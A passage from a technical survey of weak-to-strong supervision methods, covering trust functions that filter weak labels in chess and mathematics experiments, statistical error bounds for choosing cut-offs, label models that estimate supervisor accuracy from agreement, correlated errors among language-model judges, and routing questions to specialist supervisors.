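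Only about 69% of the retained labels were correct, compared with 98% for general knowledge. The unfiltered baseline was also unusually strong, because the researchers had used the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty to decide how many problems to take from that level. A public 72-billion-parameter reward model, which scores written solutions, did slightly better than the trust function in one comparison (23.3% against 22.0%) and slightly worse in another (27.5% against 27.9%). But a developer who already has such a large model for judging mathematics has little need for a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor.

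The strongest mathematical result came from a pair of models from different families. Gemma3-1B supervised Llama3.1-8B on MATH, with a trust function trained on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. The student scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on random weak labels, and 41.3% after training on the most confident ones. Training on the 500 labels that the trust function scored highest raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels. Recovery is 89.3% by Uzunoğlu and colleagues' formula; the 92.2% they report as recovery is the PGR. As with Guo and Yang's moral judgements, filtering helped most where ordinary training on weak labels made the student worse.

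### Chess, and a chain of students

The chess experiments used puzzles from the website Lichess, with the position written out as text. The trust function's training puzzles and the puzzles it scored came from separate parts of the same dataset, so the experiments did not test transfer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues first trained the supervisors on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers so that they would produce usable moves. Each student then trained on 50,000 puzzles.

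| Student | Random weak labels | Most confident | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

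The two larger OLMo2 students ended 12 to 13 points below students trained on correct labels, and the trust function was only about a point better than plain confidence. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of this shortfall, because 93% of the retained labels were correct. The students' training data may have lacked the hard puzzles that a small OLMo2 model can't solve, but the researchers tested puzzle difficulty only on Qwen3 students.

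The Qwen3 results are better, and label accuracy seems to have affected them surprisingly little. The supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, so presumably over 90% of the random weak labels were wrong. The largest student still reached 38.1% with those labels, compared with 39.9% with correct ones. This may be because the student already knew some chess and mostly had to learn how to write a move.

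Selection this strict also needs a very large supply of questions. If the supervisor is right on 6.9% of the puzzles it labels, it has to label about 690,000 of them to produce a set of 50,000 labels that is 95% accurate. Chess has that many puzzles, but many other subjects have too few questions.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used each trained student as the supervisor of a larger one, starting from Qwen3-0.6B. At the end of this chain, Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly, 46.1% when Qwen3-8B did, and 39.1% at the end of a chain without filtering. However, every new supervisor needs a trust function, and a developer probably can't train one and reuse it along the chain. *CHORD* (2026) reports a small test in which predictors of this kind fell to near-random accuracy when moved from one model to another.

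### Is the gain only from easier puzzles?

A trust function tends to select easy questions, as a confidence filter does. Lichess gives every puzzle a difficulty rating, and the selected puzzles had lower ratings than the rest. Since students can learn more from easier examples, the benefit might have come from easier puzzles rather than more accurate labels.

To test this, the researchers chose random puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the selected ones and kept the supervisor's mostly wrong labels. They also replaced every label on the selected puzzles with the dataset's correct answer.

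| Puzzles and labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles of matching difficulty, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Selected puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Selected puzzles, correct labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

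Matching the difficulty produced about four fifths of the gain for the smallest student in the table and a third for the next. Accuracy fell slightly for the two largest, so easier puzzles alone can't explain the result for large students.

The selected puzzles might still explain part of the result in combination with correct labels. The 14B student did 3.7 points better with correct labels on selected puzzles than with correct labels on random ones, so the choice of puzzles mattered even when no label was wrong. There was no experiment with correct labels on random puzzles of matching difficulty, which would settle this. "Better than correct labels" is also a misleading description of these results, because the selected weak labels beat correct labels for a different and harder set of puzzles.

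Replacing the selected weak labels with correct ones changed only 4.7% of them and slightly lowered accuracy for every student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to check the moves that the dataset counted as wrong, and found that many were at least as good as the official answer. About two thirds led to a winning checkmate. Some of the trust function's apparent mistakes were therefore good moves that the dataset didn't accept as correct.

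### What the checked labels have to cover

A trust function needs checked labels, sometimes many of them. In the side experiment on chess, it worked best with 50,000 checked puzzles, as many as in the student's whole training set. A developer with that many could train the student on them directly. For OLMo2-13B, training on 50,000 correct labels gave 54.5%, while the trust function gave 41.5%.

The method makes more sense when the checked labels come from one dataset and the developer needs the student to improve on another. Even then, the obvious alternative is to train the student on the checked dataset and hope that it generalises to the other. *Trust Functions* doesn't compare the method with this alternative.

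How well a trust function transfers depends on how different the new dataset is from the one it was trained on. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust function on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than chance. They conclude that the signal is partly tied to the format of the task.

Changing the subject may be just as damaging. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained error detectors on the internal activity of five small models in six domains, including general knowledge, law, finance and code. The average AUC was 0.78 when detectors were tested in the domain they were trained on and 0.56 when they were tested in another. The domains differ in format as well as subject (the finance task, for example, is judging the sentiment of a sentence), so the drop could come from either or both.

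Other tests have found better transfer, at least for some models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over simple guessing when it moved between question sets, while detectors for Qwen and Gemma models lost all of theirs. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), detectors trained on trivia questions had an average AUC of about 0.73 on questions about a given passage, and one for a Mistral model reached 0.85. A developer needs checked labels from a new subject to know whether a trust function will work there.

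It is also unclear how much the hidden state contributes. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first trained a predictor on everything visible from outside the model: the question, the answer, its probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUC by about 0.004 when the model had to recall the catalogue number of a security weakness and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain could not have been much larger, because the visible information was already nearly sufficient. If hidden states add as little elsewhere, the main advantage of a trust function over plain confidence is learning from checked answers, rather than reading the supervisor's internal state. Trust functions would then be more promising for human supervisors, who have no hidden state to read, because a predictor could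 still use their answers and past accuracy.

### A cut-off with an error guarantee

Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose the cut-off in an unrealistic way in their main experiments. On the general-knowledge datasets, they counted how many of the supervisor's labels were right and kept that many, up to 2,000. This made the comparison between methods fair, but a developer without the correct answers couldn't do it.

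A developer can instead set aside some checked labels from the new dataset, called a calibration set, and use them to find a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a target. Suppose $n$ calibration labels score above some cut-off and a share $r$ of them are wrong. The true error rate above that cut-off may be higher than $r$, since the sample may be lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an upper bound:

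$$U = r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk the developer accepts that the true error rate is above $U$. With $r$ = 4%, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $n$ = 500, the square root is 0.055, so the developer can be 95% sure that the error rate is below about 9.5%. With $n$ = 150, the square root is 0.100 and the bound rises to about 14%.

Only calibration labels above the cut-off count towards $n$. If a sixth of all labels score that high, the developer needs 3,000 checked labels to have 500 above the cut-off. A stricter cut-off usually lowers $r$, but it also lowers $n$, so beyond some point raising the cut-off makes the bound worse.

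The bound holds for a cut-off the developer fixes in advance. A developer who tries many cut-offs and picks the most favourable is likely to pick one whose calibration labels look good by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of cut-offs. With 100 cut-offs, $\delta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, which raises the bound from 9.5% to 12.7% in the example with 500 labels.

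The correction can make the guarantee unattainable. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues had 3,000 calibration labels, a target error rate of 10% and a $\delta$ of 0.1. Without a correction, their rule gave a cut-off of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the puzzles, and the error rate on other puzzles was below 10%. But they had tried 3,000 cut-offs, one for each score in the calibration set. With about 474 labels above the chosen cut-off, correcting for this increases the square root from 0.049 to 0.104, so the bound exceeds the 10% target even if none of those labels is wrong. The lowest corrected bound at any cut-off was 15.1%. They therefore reported the uncorrected result, which has no guarantee for a cut-off chosen this way.

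They suggest two ways round the problem. The developer can try fewer cut-offs, or choose the cut-off with half of the calibration set and compute the bound with the other half. A third way is to use a tighter bound. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible variation in the errors, which is wasteful when errors are rare. Calculating directly how likely each true error rate is to produce so few mistakes (the exact binomial bound) gives much lower figures:

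| Checked labels above the cut-off | Wrong | Hoeffding, one cut-off | Hoeffding, 100 cut-offs | Exact binomial, one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 9.5% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 6 | 14.0% | 19.9% | 7.7% |

All of these bounds assume that the calibration questions are a random sample of the questions on which the developer will use the cut-off. A developer can train a trust function on one dataset and apply it to another, but the guarantee holds only if the checked labels come from the second. This is hard to arrange when the supervisor is weaker than the student, because the questions that people can check are likely to be the easier ones, and a bound calculated on those does not apply to the rest.

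The guarantee also covers only the average error rate among the retained labels, so the error rate in one subject can still be high, as it was for law in the earlier example. A separate bound for law can use only the law labels. If 100 of the 500 calibration labels above the cut-off are for law, the square-root term rises from 0.055 to 0.12.

### A judge that can pass a case up

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) builds a system around a guarantee of this kind. The supervisor is a language model that judges which of two replies to a user, or which of two summaries, is better. If its confidence is above a cut-off, the system accepts its judgement. Otherwise the system sends the case to a stronger, more expensive model with its own cut-off. If the last model isn't confident enough either, the system gives no judgement.

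To choose each cut-off, Jung and colleagues use the exact binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the Bonferroni correction for trying many cut-offs. They start with the strictest cut-off and lower it step by step, stopping as soon as the bound exceeds the target. Suppose the true error rate first exceeds the target at a cut-off of 0.7. The procedure can end on a bad cut-off only if the test at 0.7 passes by mistake, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$, however many other cut-offs they test. With a 10% target and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the first cut-off needs at least 22 calibration labels above it to pass, even if all of them are right. With several judges, they divide $\delta$ between the judges and calibrate each one only on the cases that earlier judges passed on to it.

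They also needed a better measure of confidence, because the judges' own probabilities were badly overconfident. They showed the judge a few example decisions by one human annotator and asked it to predict that person's choice, repeated this for up to five annotators, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 judging chatbot replies, this reduced the expected calibration error from 22 points to 10 and raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.72.

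The next table shows their results on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time with a different random set of 500 calibration cases.

| How the system decides | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges cases where its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
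| GPT-4, lowest cut-off with 90% agreement on the calibration cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, cut-offs set with the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The bound matters because choosing the cut-off that just met the target on the calibration cases (third row) failed more than half of the time. The full system covered only 2 points less and succeeded in 90.8% of runs, in line with the 90% guaranteed by a $\delta$ of 0.1. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85%, it covered 63.2% of cases, and GPT-4 had to judge only about a sixth of those.

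Jung and colleagues also calibrated the system on replies from some chatbots and tested it on replies from others, to see what happens when later cases differ from the calibration cases. The system still met its target in over 90% of runs. This is encouraging, but the change was mild, since the people, the kinds of request and the task stayed the same. A change of subject could be much worse, as the trust functions show.

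The system guarantees agreement with people, not correctness. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, a user asks who Nikola Tesla was. One reply is "A great electrical engineer". The other is much longer, refers to Tesla as "she" throughout and credits "her" with discovering alternating current. Every human annotator preferred the longer reply. The weakest judge did too, with enough confidence that the system accepted its answer, which counts as a success under the guarantee because it matches the annotators' choice.

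Agreement with people may be all that a developer wants when the judge is predicting preferences between summaries. But when questions have a correct answer, the guarantee depends on how accurate the human labels in the calibration set are. If the judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of the accepted cases and people are wrong on 5% of them, the judge could be wrong on as many as 15%. The developer can't measure that 5% by calibrating on human labels, and it will be larger on questions where people are the weaker supervisor.

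## Estimating reliability by domain from agreement between supervisors

A developer with several supervisors but few checked labels can use how often the supervisors agree to judge their accuracy. If two supervisors usually agree and a third often disagrees with both, the third is probably the least accurate. Statistical methods use this idea to estimate each supervisor's accuracy, overall or in one domain, without any checked labels. But they assume that the supervisors' mistakes are independent, which is often false.

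### From patient records to label models

The classic method comes from medicine. Several observers may record different answers about the same patient, and nobody knows which answer is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. The calculation can start from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

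1. Use the current guess at the true answers to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake.
2. Use those error rates to recompute the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to more accurate observers.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose step 1 estimates that three observers answer yes-or-no questions with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy, and on one question only the most accurate observer answers "yes". If the observers err independently, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 when the truth is "yes" and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 when it is "no". If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "yes" is now 49%, because the most accurate observer's answer almost offsets the other two.

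Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, applied the same idea to supervisors that are small programs. For example, to find sentences saying that a gene causes a disease, one program might look up the pair in a database and another might search for the word "causes". Each program can also give no label. In the simplest version, program $i$ labels an example with probability $\beta_i$, and when it does, the label is right with probability $\alpha_i$. The researchers choose the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed labels most probable, allowing for either label to be the true one on each example. This kind of statistical model is called a label model.

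The label model gives each example a probability of "yes", and the student trains on those probabilities. On text from news and genetics, this beat an earlier automatic labelling method by an average of 2.34 points of F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned the approach into a general tool. Its results came within an average of 3.60% of those from large hand-labelled training sets.

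### Three supervisors are enough

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three supervisors answer yes-or-no questions, both answers are equally common, and each supervisor is as accurate on one kind as on the other. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Let $y$ be the right answer, $\lambda_i$ the label from supervisor $i$, and $p_i$ that supervisor's accuracy. The product $\lambda_i y$ is +1 when the supervisor is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

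$$a_i = p_i - (1 - p_i) = 2p_i - 1$$

A supervisor that guesses has $a = 0$, and one that is always right has $a = 1$.

The developer doesn't know $y$, but can multiply two supervisors' labels together. The result is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Because $y^2 = 1$,

$$\lambda_1 \lambda_2 = (\lambda_1 y)(\lambda_2 y)$$

If the supervisors make their mistakes independently, the average of this product is $a_1 a_2$. The other two pairs give $a_1 a_3$ and $a_2 a_3$ in the same way. The developer can calculate all three averages from the labels alone and then solve for each supervisor:

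$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(a_1 a_2)(a_1 a_3)}{a_2 a_3}}$$

Supervisors with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have $a$ values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, which gives average products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives $a_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, or 90% accuracy. The matching formulas give accuracies of 80% and 70% for the other two supervisors.

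*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) built a label model on this calculation. The model needs no repeated fitting, and on fairly simple tasks its parameters were estimated 170 times faster on average than those of earlier label models.

The method needs at least three supervisors, because two give only one equation for two unknown accuracies. The developer also has to assume that the supervisors are better than chance on the whole, because supervisors with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as those with 90%, 80% and 70%.

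### What happens when supervisors share mistakes

Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 learned from the same textbook and picked up some of the same errors. They are still 90% and 80% accurate, but both are wrong on 7.5% of questions instead of 2%. They now agree on 85% of questions, so their average product is 0.70. Supervisor 3's mistakes are still independent of theirs. The formula gives

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.32}{0.24}} \approx 0.97$$

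This raises the estimated accuracy of supervisor 1 from 90% to about 98%, and that of supervisor 2 from 80% to 86%. The estimate for supervisor 3, the only one with no borrowed errors, falls from 70% to 67%.

A developer using these estimates would also be far too confident in the combined labels. When supervisors 1 and 2 agree with each other and disagree with supervisor 3, the developer would calculate a 99.5% chance that the pair is right, but the true chance is 82%.

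With only three supervisors, the developer would probably not notice if two of them shared mistakes, because three unknown accuracies can fit almost any three products exactly. A fourth supervisor helps because there are then six products for four unknowns. If one pair shares mistakes, different groups of three will give different estimates for the same supervisor.

Adding supervisors doesn't help if they all share a misconception, because agreement measures how closely each one follows whatever they have in common, whether or not it is correct. Suppose three supervisors favor the same reading of a statute, and that reading gives the right answer on 60% of law questions. They follow it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and depart from it at random. They agree exactly as often as the independent supervisors did, so the formula again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but their real accuracies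 are 58%, 56% and 54%.

Label models can allow for related supervisors if someone specifies which ones are related. Ratner and colleagues, for instance, let users mark programs as similar or one as correcting another's mistakes. Fu and colleagues choose groups of three supervisors that contain no related pair. This information is easy to supply for programs that a developer wrote, but much harder for people or language models.

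### How far language models' mistakes overlap

Supervisors with similar backgrounds are likely to share mistakes. Two doctors may have learned the same outdated treatment at medical school. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or faulty reference answers rather than from the models' training.

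Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 2 points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. A shared architecture added nearly 8 points on the larger one. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Replacing weak supervisors with better ones may therefore make a label model's independence assumption less accurate.

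Models can also make the same errors without any known link between them. One Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on the smaller leaderboard, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a developer marking related supervisors by hand would have missed this pair.

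Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot replies is better. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\phi$, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

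$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

With $k = 9$ judges and the $\phi$ of 0.391 measured on MNLI, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. If the average correlation stayed the same, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the accuracy a majority vote would have achieved if the judges had erred independently, allowing for item difficulty.

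| | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Dawid and Skene's method beat a plain majority vote on only one of the four datasets and did worse on two. The best single judge beat both methods on three, but the developer would need checked labels to identify that judge.

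Using judges from different companies didn't make them independent. On MNLI, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel made up of the best judge from each company was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges.

Some of the "errors" on the first three datasets are matters of opinion, because the reference answer is the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On the MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth slightly more, at 2.67 independent judges. But on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, it was worth 1.99.

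Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which suggests that people share fewer mistakes than models do. But the comparison favours people because the reference answer is the human majority's label, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

### Estimating accuracy one domain at a time

To estimate reliability by domain, the developer can apply the three-supervisor formula to each domain separately. In the biology and law example, supervisor 1 is 90% accurate on 6,000 biology questions and 55% accurate on 4,000 law questions. Suppose supervisor 2 is 80% accurate in biology and 85% in law, supervisor 3 is 70% accurate in both, and the three supervisors' mistakes are independent within each domain.

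| | 1 and 2 agree | 1 and 3 agree | 2 and 3 agree | Estimated accuracy of 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 74.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| Law | 53.5% | 52.0% | 64.0% | 55%, 85%, 70% |
| Both together | 65.8% | 60.4% | 62.8% | 75%, 81%, 71% |

The separate estimates show, without any checked labels, that supervisor 1 is close to guessing in law. The pooled estimates hide this. They are also slightly wrong (the true averages are 76%, 82% and 70%) because pooling makes the supervisors' mistakes correlated. Supervisor 1 is better in biology and supervisor 2 is better in law, so when one of them is right, the other is slightly less likely to be.

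Supervisors also tend to fail together on hard questions, so smaller domains could in principle remove more of the correlation between their errors. Kohli's results suggest that the benefit is limited. Sorting the MNLI items into three bands of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, and ten bands explained 13.5%. The judges still made the same mistakes on items that people found equally hard.

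Estimates for smaller domains are also less precise because they use fewer questions. With all 6,000 biology questions, the estimate of supervisor 1's accuracy has a standard error (its typical distance from the true figure) of about 1 point. With 100 questions on a single topic, it is about 8 points. Checking 100 labels directly would give a standard error of 3 points, so agreement gives much less information per question than checked labels do, though unlabelled questions are usually easy to collect.

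The problem is worse for a supervisor that is close to guessing. In law, the average product for supervisors 1 and 3 is only 0.04. An estimate from 100 questions has a standard error of 0.10, so it will come out negative about a third of the time, even though the true average should be positive when both supervisors are better than chance.

### Clusters and neighbourhoods

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Shoring Up the Foundations*, study this trade-off for domains that an algorithm finds by itself. They use a pretrained model to turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar inputs. A standard clustering method then divides the examples into $s$ groups, and the researchers apply the three-supervisor formula within each group. Leaving aside the error that even perfect estimates would leave, and some smaller terms, they prove a bound of the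 form

$$\text{error} \le D\,d + V\,\frac{ms}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the average width of a group, $m$ is the number of supervisors and $n$ is the number of examples. $D$ is large if the right answers or the supervisors' behaviour change quickly between nearby examples, and $V$ depends on how accurate the supervisors are and how often they give a label. Using more groups makes the examples in each group more alike, which reduces $d$, but it also leaves fewer examples in each group, which increases $ms/n$.

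On six text and video tasks, the best number of groups was always between one and seven. Dividing the examples into groups raised the average score by 3.8 points over an ordinary label model, but lowered the score on two of the tasks. Using the embeddings instead to extend each supervisor's labels to similar examples it had left unlabelled added 13.1 points. (These two figures follow the paper's results table, because its text swaps them.) Combining this method with dividing the examples into groups added only about another point.

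Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, go further and make a separate estimate for every question. Their supervisors are language models that write free text, so two answers rarely match exactly. They measure the squared distance between the embeddings of two answers instead. If the models' errors are independent, the average squared distance between two models' answers is the sum of each model's average squared distance from the right answer. Three models again give three equations:

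$$e_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{12} + \delta_{13} - \delta_{23}\right)$$

where $\delta_{12}$ is the average squared distance between the answers of models 1 and 2, and $e_1$ is model 1's error. If the three errors are 1, 2 and 4, the distances are 3, 5 and 6, and the formula gives $e_1$ = ½(3 + 5 − 6) = 1.

For each question, the researchers average the distances over the most similar other questions and use the answer of the model with the smallest estimated error. On a mixture of three question-answering and text-extraction datasets, this local method reached 58.7% accuracy with four small models, compared with 51.3% for a version that used one estimate for the whole mixture and 52.3% for the best single model. With five larger models, the figures were 75.0%, 66.5% and 73.2%.

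Guha and colleagues got their best results with the smallest neighbourhood they tried, a single similar question, and results got steadily worse as the neighbourhood grew to 100 questions. They only had to pick a good model from a short list, and a noisy estimate from one very similar question may be good enough for that. A developer who needs to know whether a supervisor is 90% or 75% accurate in some domain couldn't rely on one question and would still need enough examples from that domain.

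Domains based on subject headings such as "biology" and "law" are easy to understand and check, but they can hide an area like contract law, where the supervisor in the earlier example was reliable. Clustering might find that area if contract questions have similar embeddings. However, embeddings capture what a model treats as similar, and a supervisor's reliability may depend on something else, such as whether a law has changed since the supervisor studied it.

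Clustering still needs some checked labels, too. Chen and colleagues used a small hand-labelled set to choose the number of groups. They also assumed they knew the share of "yes" answers in each group or could tune it as another setting.

### Why accurate estimates may still not be enough

Even perfect estimates of accuracy don't tell the developer which labels are best for the student. For squared error and students that are linear in their labels, Li and Cai give an exact account of what the student takes from several supervisors. In the simplest case, where training on correct labels gives the best answer that the student can represent,

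$$\text{student's error} = A + \lVert P e_w \rVert^2$$

$A$ is the error that remains when the student trains on correct labels. The developer gives the supervisors weights that add up to 1, and $e_w$ is the weighted average of the supervisors' errors. $P$ keeps only the part of those errors that the student can represent, and the squared double bars mean the average squared size.

The developer can't work out $P e_w$ from unlabelled questions, because it depends on the truth. Li and Cai show this with two imaginary worlds. Each question has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Two supervisors give numerical answers:

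$$g_1 = 2u + z + v \qquad\qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

The right answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ in world A and $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ in world B. The questions and the supervisors' answers are the same in both worlds, and so is any student trained on them. The table gives average squared errors.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 alone | 4.25 | 8.25 |
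| Student with weights of 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Student with weights of 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Student with equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The best weights for one world favour the wrong supervisor in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which world the developer is in. Equal weights are a safe compromise, but not the best choice in either world. Whether to train a student at all also depends on the world, since training on supervisor 1 alone produces a student worse than its supervisor in world A and better in world B.

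The example also shows that the most accurate labels may not be the most useful for training the student. In world A, label error is lowest when supervisor 1 has a weight of 0.7, but the best weight for the student is 0.625. Raising the weight from 0.625 to 0.7 reduces an error in $v$, which the student can't learn anyway.

Checked labels solve the problem because they let the developer estimate the one missing number, $c$, which is the average of the right answer multiplied by $u$. It is 0.5 in world A and −0.5 in world B, and the best weight for supervisor 1 is $\tfrac{1}{2} + c/4$. If the developer estimates $c$ from $n$ randomly chosen checked labels, the student's expected error is $1/n$ above the minimum. With 25 checked labels the excess is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

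In general, choosing the weights for $m$ supervisors requires at most $m - 1$ such numbers, however complex the student is. That is far less than the developer would need to train the student on checked labels alone. With at least three supervisors, a single number can be enough if each supervisor's error is unrelated to what the student would learn from the other supervisors. This independence assumption is different from Dawid and Skene's, and unlabelled data can't confirm it.

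The proofs in *Accuracy Is Not Value* do not cover nonlinear fine-tuning, and its experiments all use synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai built the supervisors for that experiment and leave open whether real supervisors behave the same way.

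A random sample of checked labels may miss rare kinds of question. If a domain makes up 1% of the questions, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none from it. A developer who wants to know how far to trust each supervisor in that domain would have to seek out questions from it, which requires knowing beforehand that the domain exists.

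## Assigning each question to a specialist supervisor

A developer who discards a supervisor's law labels still needs law labels, and could use a specialist supervisor, which is reliable in one domain and poor in others, to provide them. A developer with several specialists has to choose which one labels each question, a step called routing.

### Two supervisors with opposite strengths

In the running example, supervisor 1 is 90% accurate on 6,000 biology questions and 55% accurate on 4,000 law questions. Suppose the developer adds a second supervisor that is 55% accurate in biology and 90% accurate in law. Sending each question to the specialist in its subject gives 10,000 labels that are 90% accurate. Keeping only supervisor 1's biology labels gives the same accuracy but covers only 6,000 questions.

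In this example, misrouting a question, or sending it to the wrong specialist, lowers the chance of a correct label from 90% to 55%. If the developer misroutes 10% of questions at random, label accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 55% = 86.5%.

| Who labels the 10,000 questions | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 labels everything | 76% |
| Supervisor 2 labels everything | 69% |
| A coin toss decides for each question | 72.5% |
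| Routing, 10% misrouted | 86.5% |
| Perfect routing | 90% |

Routing produces more accurate labels than supervisor 1 alone as long as fewer than 40% of questions go to the wrong specialist. But if a tenth of the questions are misrouted and they make up an entire topic, such as medical negligence, then 45% of the labels on that topic are wrong.

Voting can't replace routing here. Two votes on a yes-or-no question either agree or tie, and if the supervisors' mistakes are independent, they tie on 46% of questions. The specialist is right in 88% of those ties, but the votes don't show which supervisor is the specialist. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem. With five supervisors, each 90% accurate in its own subject and 55% accurate in the other four, a majority vote is right only 72% of the time, because the other four often outvote the specialist.

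### Why the router is hard to train

In this example, each question goes to a supervisor according to its subject heading. Many real questions have no reliable heading, so the developer may want to train a router, a model that assigns each question to a supervisor.

The standard way to assign questions to specialists is a mixture of experts, in which a router weights several expert models for each input. During training, the router learns from correct labels to favour whichever expert is usually right on each subject, such as law. A developer with only weak labels can't train a router this way. Agreement between supervisors can stand in for correct labels only if their mistakes are close to independent.

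*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) proposes using the student to choose the supervisor instead. After some training, the student is often better than any of its supervisors, so its answers may be good enough to guide the choice.

### How co-supervised learning works

Liu and Alahi arrange the supervisors in a hierarchy. At the top is one generalist that covers everything. The next level has two specialists that cover half of the material each, and lower levels divide it more finely. The supervisors themselves never change. Training goes as follows:

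1. The student trains on the generalist's labels, as in the ordinary weak-to-strong experiment.
2. Every specialist at the next level labels every example.
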